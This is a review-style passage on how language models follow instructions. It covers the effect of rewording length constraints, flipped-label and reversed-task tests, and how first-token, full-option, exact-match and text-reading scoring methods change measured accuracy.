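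The table shows how often the answer had exactly the right length. The last four rows come from a second run, in which the plain wording scored 49.2%, so chance differences between runs are small.

| Wording | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 82.3% | 62.7% | 53.7% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | 80.3% | 56.7% | 54.7% |
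| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | 81.3% | 52.7% | 48.0% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | 79.3% | 64.7% | 38.3% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 38.3% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 79.0% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% | 67.0% | 62.3% | 27.7% |
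| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0% | 67.7% | 57.7% | 40.0% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2% | 59.7% | 54.3% | 27.3% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% | 23.3% |

Negation alone doesn't explain the pattern, since models followed "Do not fail to" as often as the plain wording. Zhan and colleagues also tested two positively worded instructions on nine of the models. A longer one lowered compliance from 54.9% to 48.2%, and one that put the number near the end lowered it to 36.7%. Compliance with "Avoid using any number of words other than N" was not much lower, at 33.8%.

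The wording also affected how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording and fifth with "Use no word count except N". Of the pairs of models that could be ranked under both wordings, 24.1% switched order. When asked for gold's chemical symbol in five words, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" with the plain wording. With the "except" wording, it wrote only "Au", the usual answer when no length is set.

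Wording also affected compliance with other constraints, though not always in the same direction. Six models used a required keyword exactly once in 77.4% of answers under a positive instruction and 44.3% under an "avoid" instruction. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance fell only from 89.4% to 80.6%. For JSON, a strict data format, compliance was highest under the "avoid" wording, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

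### Are current models steadier?

Newer models probably handle ordinary rephrasing more reliably than older ones. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on IFEval prompts and three rephrasings of each. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts and all four versions of 90.4%. For a GPT-3.5 model from 2023, the figures were 61.6% and 48.4%. Of the original prompts each model satisfied, GPT-5 failed at least one rephrasing for about 6%, and the GPT-3.5 model for about 21%.

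Requiring a model to pass all four versions of a prompt lowers any score that starts below 100%, unless the failures fall on the same prompts. If failures were independent across wordings, GPT-5 would pass all four versions 0.959⁴ ≈ 84.6% of the time, and the older model 0.616⁴ ≈ 14.4%. Both did better than that, so much of the failure comes from prompts that are hard in any wording. Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-5 falls to 78.4% across ten versions of each prompt, but six of those ten add a requirement or change the task or its constraints, so that drop does not measure sensitivity to wording.

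A more recent result supports the same conclusion. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. The study used one model to reword the questions and two others to check that the meaning had stayed the same. None of the four models tested changed its choices by a statistically reliable amount on the 262 rewrites that passed this check.

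Newer models show little sign of progress on awkward wordings. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, loses about 33 points between the plain wording and the worst one in the table, while GPT-5.5 loses about 30 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 58. Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, and a model that could draft and count before answering might do much better. Nobody seems to have tested models from 2026 on Sun and colleagues' instructions, so there is no direct comparison with the 2023 results.

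Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to wording either. Sun and colleagues found that the performance gap between seen and unseen instructions did not narrow as models grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score how well a robot's actions fit an instruction. Within two model families, the larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

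### What sensitivity to wording shows

If a model's score changes when only the wording of the instruction changes, its responses depend on something besides the instruction's meaning. This doesn't prove that the model fails to understand the instruction.

Some of the change may come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 templates per benchmark, which differed in wording and in details such as option labels. When they scored one model, Gemma-2, by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another model judged the full replies, the standard deviation was half a point. A steady average can still hide changes on individual questions. Human graders found that only 73% of questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly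 under all 12. The scoring problem applies to Sun and colleagues, who also compared option probabilities, but not to word counts, which a program calculates from the finished reply.

Some rewordings also change the meaning, or at least make it less clear. Zhan and colleagues asked five people what their wordings required. For "Use no word count except N", 90% of the judgements were that the answer must have exactly N words, so ambiguity might explain a little of the drop. It can't explain the result for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", because all five people read that wording correctly at every length and the models still scored 12 points lower. But the five people only interpreted the instructions, and people might also make more mistakes with the awkward wordings if they had to write eight-word answers themselves. The audit therefore shows that models are sensitive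 to wording, but it doesn't show whether they are more sensitive than people.

Task difficulty also matters. Writing exactly eight words is hard for these models, and a small disturbance can make a borderline answer too long or too short. Under "avoid" wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 58.3% to 41.7% on exact counts, but only from 100% to 98.7% when 8 to 12 words were allowed. It evidently understood the "avoid" wording in the easier task, so at least some of its failures on exact counts probably came from difficulty producing the exact number of words rather than from misunderstanding the instruction.

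Training can directly make a model sensitive to wording. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026), researchers used a single English phrasing to train a model to write music that meets stated constraints. A new phrasing then lowered the share of pieces meeting all the constraints by about 12 points, compared with 5 points for the untrained model. Drawing each training prompt from three phrasings removed the effect but lowered performance on mixed problems by about 6 points. This is the best evidence here that a model's skill can depend on familiar wording and that more varied training can reduce that dependence, though it comes from one narrow task.

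Consistent answers across paraphrases don't prove that a model follows instructions either, since a model that ignored its instructions entirely would also be perfectly consistent. T0++ came close to this when it scored 78% on both the right question and the one about grammar. The same behavior could explain why the models of 2021 look too insensitive to instructions and those of 2023 too sensitive. A model that identifies a familiar task from the format and a few cues will do that task even when the instruction asks for another, and may fail to recognize the task when the cues are unfamiliar.

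A convincing test therefore has to vary meaning and wording together. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) does this for instructions about effort. Telling three models to try several approaches, think deeply or be as certain as possible made them reason more, and so did all four paraphrases of each instruction. Adding text of the same length without such a request left the amount of reasoning within 5% of normal, and five phrasings of a request for economy reduced it by 7 to 15%. The models therefore responded to what the request meant, even when its wording changed. However, asking a model to think harder is common and fits what it already tends to do, so this result is only weak evidence about instructions that are rare or that conflict with a model's existing tendencies.

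## Tasks whose usual answer is reversed

Rewording an instruction tests whether a model keeps the same answer when it should. Reversing the task changes the correct answer, so the model must go against its prior to follow the instruction.

### Natural, neutral and flipped labels

Verbalizer manipulation applies this idea to classification. A verbalizer maps a task's true labels to the words the instruction tells the model to output. Li, Yan and colleagues introduced the method in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. For film reviews, their instruction tells the model to output one word if the review is positive and another if it is negative. They then change only those two words. The table shows what happens with the positive review "lovely and poignant".

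| Labels | Word for a positive review | Word for a negative review | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive | negative | positive |
| Neutral | foo | bar | foo |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative |

With natural labels, the instruction matches the model's prior. With neutral labels such as "foo", the model has to use the mapping in the instruction, because nothing about the word "foo" suggests praise. With flipped labels, the model has to judge the review as usual and then output the word it would normally use for the opposite judgement.

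Li and colleagues applied the method to nine datasets. The tasks included classifying sentiment or emotion and judging whether one sentence implies another, whether two sentences mean the same, or whether a description is subjective. Each dataset had twelve label sets, of which three were natural, six neutral and three flipped. The neutral sets used every pair of labels in both orders, so a model that happened to associate "foo" with praise would gain in one order and lose in the other. They tested each model on 100 examples for each combination of dataset and label set, or 10,800 items in total.

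### What a score below chance means

Each task has two labels, so random guessing scores 50%. Suppose a model judges a share a of the reviews correctly, applies the flipped mapping to a share f of them, and gives its usual label for the rest. If the two are independent, its score on flipped labels is

f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a).

A model that judges 95% of reviews correctly but never swaps the labels as instructed scores 5%, while a model that can't tell good reviews from bad ones scores 50% whether or not it swaps them. A score far below 50% therefore shows that the model solved the task and then gave the usual label. The score doesn't show why the model didn't swap the labels. It might have overlooked the instruction, or treated it as a mistake and corrected it.

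Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. The model might be guessing, applying the mapping half the time, or always giving the same word. An average near 50% can also occur when the model nearly always follows the instruction on some datasets and almost never does on others.

The meaning of a low score also depends on the answer key. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in the prompt's solved examples but graded the models against the true labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the flipped examples, while GPT-3 fell only to about chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) flipped the answer key too, and instruction-tuned models scored well below chance because they kept giving the usual labels.

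### From Flan-T5 to GPT-4

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, with other OpenAI models and three open families, Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML. Larger models generally did better on neutral labels, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 did almost as well with them as with natural ones. These three could evidently apply an arbitrary mapping given in the instruction, so they were doing more than recognising a familiar task.

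With flipped labels, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below 50%, and larger OPT-IML models did worse than smaller ones. Vicuna and the OpenAI models improved with size but still did worse than with natural labels. The gap across the three flipped sets was 11.8 points for ChatGPT and 15.7 for GPT-4. The hardest set swapped the task's own label names, such as "positive" and "negative". In a rerun with later versions of the two models, ChatGPT scored 52.1% on this set and GPT-4 scored 58.4%, compared with 81.8% and 89.4% on natural labels.

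GPT-4 followed the flipped instruction on one dataset and almost completely ignored it on another, although its overall score looks like guessing. In the original run, when Li and colleagues swapped the label names for film reviews, GPT-4's score fell by only 5% and ChatGPT's rose by 1%. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs, the instruction was to output "contradiction" when the first sentence implied the second. GPT-4's score fell by 99% and ChatGPT's by 96%.

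Li and colleagues suggest that judging whether one sentence implies another takes more reasoning than judging sentiment, which makes flipped labels harder to apply. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved both models' performance on the inference tasks, which supports this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT handled flipped labels well on one set of paraphrase questions and badly on another, though the task was much the same. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 stayed 24.3 points below its score on natural labels, and the largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models stayed below chance.

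Adding four solved examples with flipped labels raised GPT-4's score from 58.4% to 88.4%, close to the 91.7% it reached with four examples and natural labels. ChatGPT improved by only about four points. GPT-4 was therefore able to do the flipped tasks, but the written instruction alone often failed to make it do them.

Conventional instruction tuning may have contributed to the problem by strengthening the prior that a conflicting instruction has to overcome. The symbol-tuning study reports that pretrained models could follow flipped examples to some extent and that instruction tuning weakened this ability. Symbol tuning trains a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it has to infer their meaning from the prompt. This brought scores on flipped labels back up to chance or slightly higher.

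Small models from 2024 and 2025 had similar trouble. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the flipped sentiment label about 52% of the time. It was right more than 92% of the time with correct examples, so it was not guessing and must have followed the flipped examples on roughly half the items. But the written instruction still asked for ordinary classification, so in some of the apparent failures the model may have been following the instruction instead of the examples. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is true by definition. The rate counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

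### Vision-language models and extra words

More recently, researchers have used verbalizer manipulation to check whether further training damages a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) added an image encoder to two Llama chat models and tuned them on conversations about images. They then tested the models on the nine classification datasets as plain text. Tuning on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used dataset with no instructions about output format, lowered scores on natural, neutral and flipped labels.

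Part of that decline has nothing to do with flipped labels. Shiono and colleagues scored the outputs with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are correct) and recall (the share of the expected words that it produced):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the expected output is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", the scoring program drops "the" and finds one correct word among the remaining four. Recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. The model chose the right label but loses more than half the credit because it wrote a full sentence. It broke the instruction to output only the label, but that is a different failure from giving the usual answer.

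Adding 5,000 examples with format instructions raised F1 for both models. Recall, averaged over all three kinds of label, rose from 49.9% to 59.8% for the model built on Llama 2, but only from 66.9% to 67.4% for the one built on Llama 3.1. The added examples therefore mainly taught the Llama 3.1 model to leave out the extra words.

### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

A model can lose points on a flipped-label test by misjudging the review or by ignoring the flipped labels, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for models that accept images, partly avoids this problem by comparing a model's answer under new labels with its original answer. Farajidizaji and Raina instead count only the items that the model has shown it can solve.

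They tested Qwen3.5 models of five sizes on three tasks, each with three datasets:

- On multiple-choice questions, the changed instruction asks for an incorrect option.
- On positive and negative texts, it asks for the opposite sentiment.
- On arithmetic word problems, it asks for twice the answer.

The results are averages over three wordings of each instruction. The models ran with their reasoning mode off. For the first two tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina took the most probable option letter or sentiment word as the answer, and for arithmetic they took the last number in the written response.

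If y is the true answer, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate is

IFFR = P(answer under the changed instruction = y | answer under the usual instruction = y).

Suppose two models each give the true answer to 27 of 100 reversed items, all of which they also solve under the usual instruction. They look equally obedient on the reversed items alone. But if the first model solves only 30 items under the usual instruction, its IFFR is 27/30, or 90%, meaning it changes its answer on only 10% of the items it knows. If the second solves 90, its IFFR is 27/90, or 30%, meaning it changes its answer on 70% of them.

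The table gives the IFFR for each model size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect option | RACE-Middle | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| Incorrect option | ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| Incorrect option | OpenBookQA | 70.6% | 83.6% | 30.8% | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Opposite sentiment | Multi-class Sentiment | 95.7% | 89.8% | 29.5% | 20.0% | 2.7% |
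| Opposite sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes | 93.6% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 8.6% |
| Opposite sentiment | FinancialPhraseBank | 97.7% | 94.1% | 32.5% | 57.3% | 2.4% |
| Twice the answer | MAWPS | 60.8% | 24.2% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Twice the answer | Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Twice the answer | MultiArith | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

The smallest models answered almost as if the instruction had not changed. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the correct option for 81.1% of RACE-Middle questions when asked for the correct one and for 80.6% when asked for an incorrect one. On all three sentiment datasets, the smallest model named the true sentiment slightly more often when asked for the opposite than when asked for the true one.

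On the multiple-choice sets, the IFFR fell from 71–96% in the smallest model to 0.5–4% in the largest. All five models come from one family and share a training recipe, so this is better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison between different companies' models. But the decline was not steady. The 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest one on every multiple-choice set, and the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one on two of the three sentiment sets.

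Wording explains much of that second reversal. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model's IFFR had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. The average was 57%, so a spread that wide is possible only if the rate was below 10% for one wording and above 80% for another. At this size, the model could follow the instruction but did so only when Farajidizaji and Raina phrased it in certain ways.

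IFFR also has a chance level. A model that answered the reversed four-option questions at random would still pick the correct option 25% of the time, giving it an IFFR of 25%, about the same as the 9-billion-parameter model's on RACE-Middle. With two sentiment labels, the chance level is 50%. A rate of 98% on four-option questions is as informative as accuracy far below chance on flipped labels, but a rate of 25% could come from obeying the instruction most of the time or from choosing at random.

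MultiArith is the clearest exception to the effect of size. The largest model solved 97.0% of the 180 problems normally, but its IFFR was 17.7% (about 31 unchanged answers), compared with 5.2% (about seven) for the 9-billion-parameter model. The reason is unclear. The largest model's rate varied by nearly nine points across wordings, so some wordings may have worked much worse than others. The formula also counts any answer other than the original as compliance. If the true answer is 12, answering 23 lowers the IFFR as much as correctly answering 24. The smaller model's low rate may therefore include failed attempts at doubling. The sentiment task doesn't have this problem because the only other label is the requested one.

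### Instructions that transform the answer

Many everyday instructions ask for the right answer in another form, rather than for a wrong answer. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) added instructions of this kind to questions from five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. A model might have to print the correct answer in capitals, spell it backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or list only the incorrect options in order. The model could reason before answering, and its final answer had to match the expected text exactly to be scored as correct.

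Even the simplest change, printing the text of the correct option instead of its letter, lowered models' scores by about 20% on average, according to Murthy and colleagues. Some models kept printing letters, and others reasoned without giving a final answer. In the paper's results table, the average drop is smaller, at about 8 points, or roughly 15% of the original scores. GPT-4o and the open models with more than 30 billion parameters lost 1 to 7 points, while GPT-4o mini lost 14.

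Scores fell much more when models had to change the answer further. GPT-4o scored 81% when it printed option letters and lost an average of 29 points across the types of instruction. Llama-3.1-405B started at 83% and lost 34 points. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost about nine tenths of its original score. These losses reflect more than a tendency to give the usual answer. Spelling a phrase backwards is difficult for a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens, and exact-match scoring counts one misplaced letter the same as no attempt. Murthy and colleagues' results therefore tend to overstate how often models ignore an instruction, while IFFR tends to understate how often they fail to carry it out.

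Murthy and colleagues included some instructions that should have had no effect, which they call distractor instructions. For example, a model told to add one to the answer if it is a number should leave the answer unchanged if it is a word. These instructions lowered scores by 5 to 20% in models of every size. The strongest models still lost 10 to 15% on most types, and 35% on those involving reversed or changed letters, though some of those partly applied to the answer. The model's prior can't explain these losses, since a model that ignored the extra instruction would have lost nothing. Here the models gave the instruction too much influence. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the drops are probably a different size in current models.

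### Soccer with different rules

In the doubling task and the letter-reversal task, the unusual instruction also adds a step. *Absurd World* changes the rules without making the work harder. A model reads the commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per team and has to name the winner. Under the ordinary rules, each hit scores a point and the higher score wins. The changed rules might award a point for each miss, give the win to the lower score, or have the teams shoot a net at a ball, but the model still only has to count to five for each team.

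The study used 14 models and 100 games per set of rules. The two reasoning models made no mistakes under any set of rules. When misses scored points, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.6% for the five cheaper models without reasoning, and from 93.7% to 84.6% for the seven more expensive ones. Gemma-2-27B's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%. The design isolates the effect of changing a rule because the arithmetic stays the same and the ordinary game provides a baseline.

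These results don't show that habits from real soccer caused the errors. The researchers say the models could have been wrong by chance, since they were less confident in their wrong answers. Two of the rules also give reason to doubt that soccer habits were the cause. One awards points for misses, and the other gives the win to the lower score. Because each team takes five shots, the team with the most misses always has the fewest hits, so both rules produce the same winner and reverse the usual result. If models were just naming the usual winner, the two rules should be about equally hard. But the group of more expensive models scored 84.6% when misses counted and 91.0% when the lower score won, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 100% and 78%. Different models seem to have had trouble with different rules.

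### Has scale removed the failure?

Recent models largely succeed at simple reversals. When asked to choose a wrong option, the largest Qwen3.5 model almost always did so without reasoning first, even though it is small by current standards. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested GPT-6-astra and other recent models, gives the example of a contract question that a model answers wrongly without the contract's own definition of a term and correctly with it.

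Similar evidence comes from text versions of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a written colour label and a conflicting colour word and told them to ignore the word. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% without conflict to 55.5% with it, and the models gave the word they were supposed to ignore 37.6% of the time. People's accuracy on the original test fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate only about 4 points more than it did in people, and the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. The comparison with people is rough, because they saw coloured words under time pressure while the models read text, but the difference between small and large models doesn't depend on it.

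Redefined symbols in technical work may still cause failures. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports that, on a set of 30 digital-circuit tasks, models went back to the standard meanings of logic operators that the prompt had redefined. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) uses a similar test for programming languages, including rules that swap the usual meanings of operators. Such tasks require a model to keep to the new meaning at every step, whereas a model asked to pick a wrong option has to depart from its habit only once. Thirty tasks are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the extra steps make it harder to tell whether an error comes from reverting to the old meaning or is an ordinary mistake.

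Correct answers can also hide a remaining pull toward the prior. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a temporary definition, such as "doctor" meaning "forest", and asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer, "forest", to the familiar associate, "hospital":

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital).

The control prompt gave the same definition to a word with no strong associations, such as "class". The interference is S for the control minus S for "doctor". For one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, S was about 16.6 in the control and 8.0 with "doctor". The familiar meaning of "doctor" had therefore cut S by about half, but an accuracy test would show no error, because "forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital".

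Average interference was positive in all 11 models Wang tested, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. It ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar meaning cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of roughly 4 to 15. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference after Wang adjusted for other differences. Scale therefore seems to weaken the prior's influence as well as hide it, at least up to 9 billion parameters. A small remaining influence may not matter when a model strongly favours the correct answer, but it could lead to a wrong answer when awkward wording or a long task has already weakened that preference.

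The best direct test of whether newer models have also overcome the harder conflicts would be to run Li and colleagues' flipped inference labels on the strongest models of 2026, with and without reasoning. GPT-4 failed almost completely on those labels, though it followed the same kind of instruction on film reviews. No such results for the newer models appear to be available.

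## How multiple-choice scoring changes the conclusion

Many tests of reversed instructions use multiple-choice questions or fixed labels because a program can grade them. But the program first has to identify which option the model chose, and there are several methods for doing this. The same reply can be counted as right, wrong or no answer, depending on the method.

### Four ways to score one reply

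First-token scoring treats the most probable option label at the first position of the reply as the model's answer. Its restricted form ignores every token except the labels. The method always returns one of the options, and it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything.

A second method scores the full text of each option. If an option consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, ..., wₖ and follows the prompt x, its score is

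log P(option | x) = log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + ... + log p(wₖ | x, w₁, ..., wₖ₋₁),

and the option with the highest score is the answer. Every extra token can only lower the total, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the researcher adjusts for length. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, describe another problem from earlier research, which is that common phrases absorb probability even when a rarer phrase is the intended answer.

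The other two methods let the model write a reply. Exact-match scoring, as in Kung and Peng's experiments, accepts a reply only if it contains the expected answer and nothing else. In the other method, a person, a pattern-matching program or another model finds the model's choice in the generated text.

Suppose a prompt asks a four-option question and tells the model to reply with only a letter. For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "The", 0.04 to B, 0.03 to A, 0.02 to C and 0.01 to D. It then writes "The answer is A".

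| Method | Recorded answer | Grade if A is right | Grade if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted first-token scoring | B | Wrong | Right |
| Exact match | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reading the text | A | Right | Wrong |

These numbers don't determine the result of full-option scoring, which depends on the wording of the four options.

Option mass is the total probability the model gives to the permitted answers at the position being scored. Here it is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.10. Researchers often divide each option's probability by this total, which would give B 40% and make it look like a reasonably confident choice. After rescaling, readers can't see that the model was nine times as likely to begin with "The" as with one of the four letters.

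Reading the text is the best of these methods for telling whether the model knew the answer. Exact match is better for testing whether the model obeyed the instruction to reply with only a letter, and the model did not obey it. Restricted scoring measures neither in this case, because it records a letter the model never chose.

### When the first token and the text disagree

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, measured how often this happens. They gave MMLU questions to four chat models and told them to answer with a single letter. They then trained another model on human-labelled replies to identify which option each written reply chose, and it was correct at least about 99% of the time.

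They also measured how steady the answers were when they shuffled the options. If P(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose answer a, the entropy of its answers is

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a).

Entropy is 0 when the model always chooses the same answer and 1 when it divides its choices evenly between two.

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy: first token | Accuracy: text | Entropy: first token | Entropy: text |
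|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For three of the models, the written answers were more accurate and steadier than the first-token answers. They were also steadier when the questions contained typing errors or swapped words. Mistral usually began its answer with an option's letter, so its written and first-token answers were nearly the same. After typing errors, its written answers were very slightly less steady than its first-token answers, partly because it sometimes refused to answer or wrote that no option was correct, which first-token scoring can't record.

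Some of the disagreement between first-token scores and written answers arises because Llama 2 begins its replies with a space and Gemma usually repeats "Answer:" before giving the letter. Wang and colleagues tried scoring the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This helped slightly, but the resulting answers were still less steady than the written ones. They also tried PriDe, a method that corrects first-token scores for a preference for particular letters. In the two models whose first-token and written answers differed more than half the time, the written answers still showed less of this preference than the corrected scores.

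These models often added words when told to give only a letter, but their choices were more consistent than first-token scoring suggested. Using that method alone would have made some formatting habits look like unstable answers.

### Scoring the answer to another question

A model can follow every instruction in a prompt and still get a meaningless score if the scoring program reads the wrong position in the reply. Guo and colleagues studied a prompt that quotes a reading-comprehension question, its four options and its closing instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The model must then estimate how many of 100 readers would answer correctly with only a short note about the passage, replying with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The program compares the probabilities of those numbers at the first position in the reply.

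In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 at the first position, while the five numbers together received about five trillionths. When allowed to write freely, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line, answering the quoted question first and making the forecast second. The program read only the first position.

This was typical of the model. An answer letter was the most probable first token for 118 of 120 prompts, and the median option mass was about one quadrillionth. Half of the prompts contained a note about an unrelated passage, and a letter was still the most probable first token for 58 of those 60, so the model was not just copying an answer from the note.

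Rescaling the tiny probabilities of the five numbers still produces a normal-looking forecast. Guo and colleagues used AUC to compare these forecasts with one reader model's results. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the reader got right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, so chance is 0.5. Three Qwen3 models had an average AUC of 0.493 over 240 passages.

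The researchers then supplied the start of the reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and scored the next token. With this answer stem and the same options and rescaling, the average AUC rose to 0.615. The median option mass rose from below one half to above it in all nine models they tested with a fixed note.

The stem fixed only part of the problem. An AUC of 0.615 is weak, and the forecasts' average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time. High option mass does not guarantee a useful score. Deleting the quoted instruction also put nearly all of the Qwen3 models' probability on the five numbers, but across the three Qwen3 models and a Llama model, the resulting forecasts had an AUC about 0.05 lower than with the stem.

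A score can still be useful when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating model confidence. One of its measures asks a model whether a proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score. On 500 trivia questions, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 0.00000005 in three Qwen3 models. The probability of "True" alone ranked the models' right and wrong answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.473. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.860.

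Low option mass is best treated as a warning that the score may not measure what it is supposed to, which the researcher has to check separately.

### The same questions at 77% and 21%

A mismatch between prompt and scoring position can also make a capable model appear to know nothing. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote answers to chat-format prompts, and 75.2% when those prompts included five solved examples. It scored 75.8% when Verma compared the likelihoods of the choices after a plain-text prompt with five examples. But when Verma compared the likelihoods of the answer letters at the first position after a chat-format prompt, it scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

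The model's weights were the same each time, so the lowest score can't be a fair measure of its knowledge. Verma attributes the low score to a chat format that did not reliably put the answer letter where the program looked for it. The difference between written answers and first-token scoring was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so researchers can't correct the problem by adding a fixed number of points to every first-token score. Verma did not establish why the models differed.

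Extracting answers from generated text can also introduce large errors. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. In a related experiment, the model scored 93.2% when replies were limited to 1,024 tokens but only 0.08% when they were limited to eight, because almost none of the short replies reached an answer.

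A written answer may also contain less information than the probabilities behind it. In the forecasting experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of the 240 passages. Guo and colleagues found that the probabilities after the answer stem ranked the reader's results better than such written forecasts did. The text is usually the better source for finding out which option a model chose, but it may not be for measuring how strongly the model favoured that option.

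### How much of the Atomic Instruction Gap is disobedience?

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* uses exact match, which avoids the problems of first-token scoring but counts a right choice in the wrong form as an error. It tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU questions whose options were labeled with numbers, letters or Roman numerals. A typical instruction was "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." The models averaged 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Ten models scored below chance with Roman numerals.

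One model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals. The content of the questions did not change, so the models can't have lost the relevant knowledge. The researchers conclude that the models fail to carry out very simple instructions.

Some models clearly disobeyed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, 98.8% of replies were permitted labels when the labels were numbers, but only 51.2% were when they were letters and 44.1% when they were Roman numerals. When the researchers also accepted numbers as valid replies, the average shares for letters and Roman numerals rose to about 78% and 73%. So in a little over half of the invalid replies, models answered with a number after being told to use another kind of label.

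The recount covered only the form of the replies. The researchers did not grade them again, so it is unclear how many of those replies contained the right answer or how much a more lenient scorer would have raised accuracy. A reply of "3" might have meant the third option or been the model's own result for a calculation.

About a fifth of the replies to the letter prompts were neither a permitted letter nor a numeral. Exact match gives "B. Kidney" the same zero as a refusal, even though "B. Kidney" names an option and only adds its text. Two Phi-3 models scored about 64% on MMLU when the options were labeled with numbers and almost zero with the other labels. Accepting numerals on MMLU-Pro did not raise their scores. Consistently adding the option's text would produce this pattern, but so would other formatting errors.

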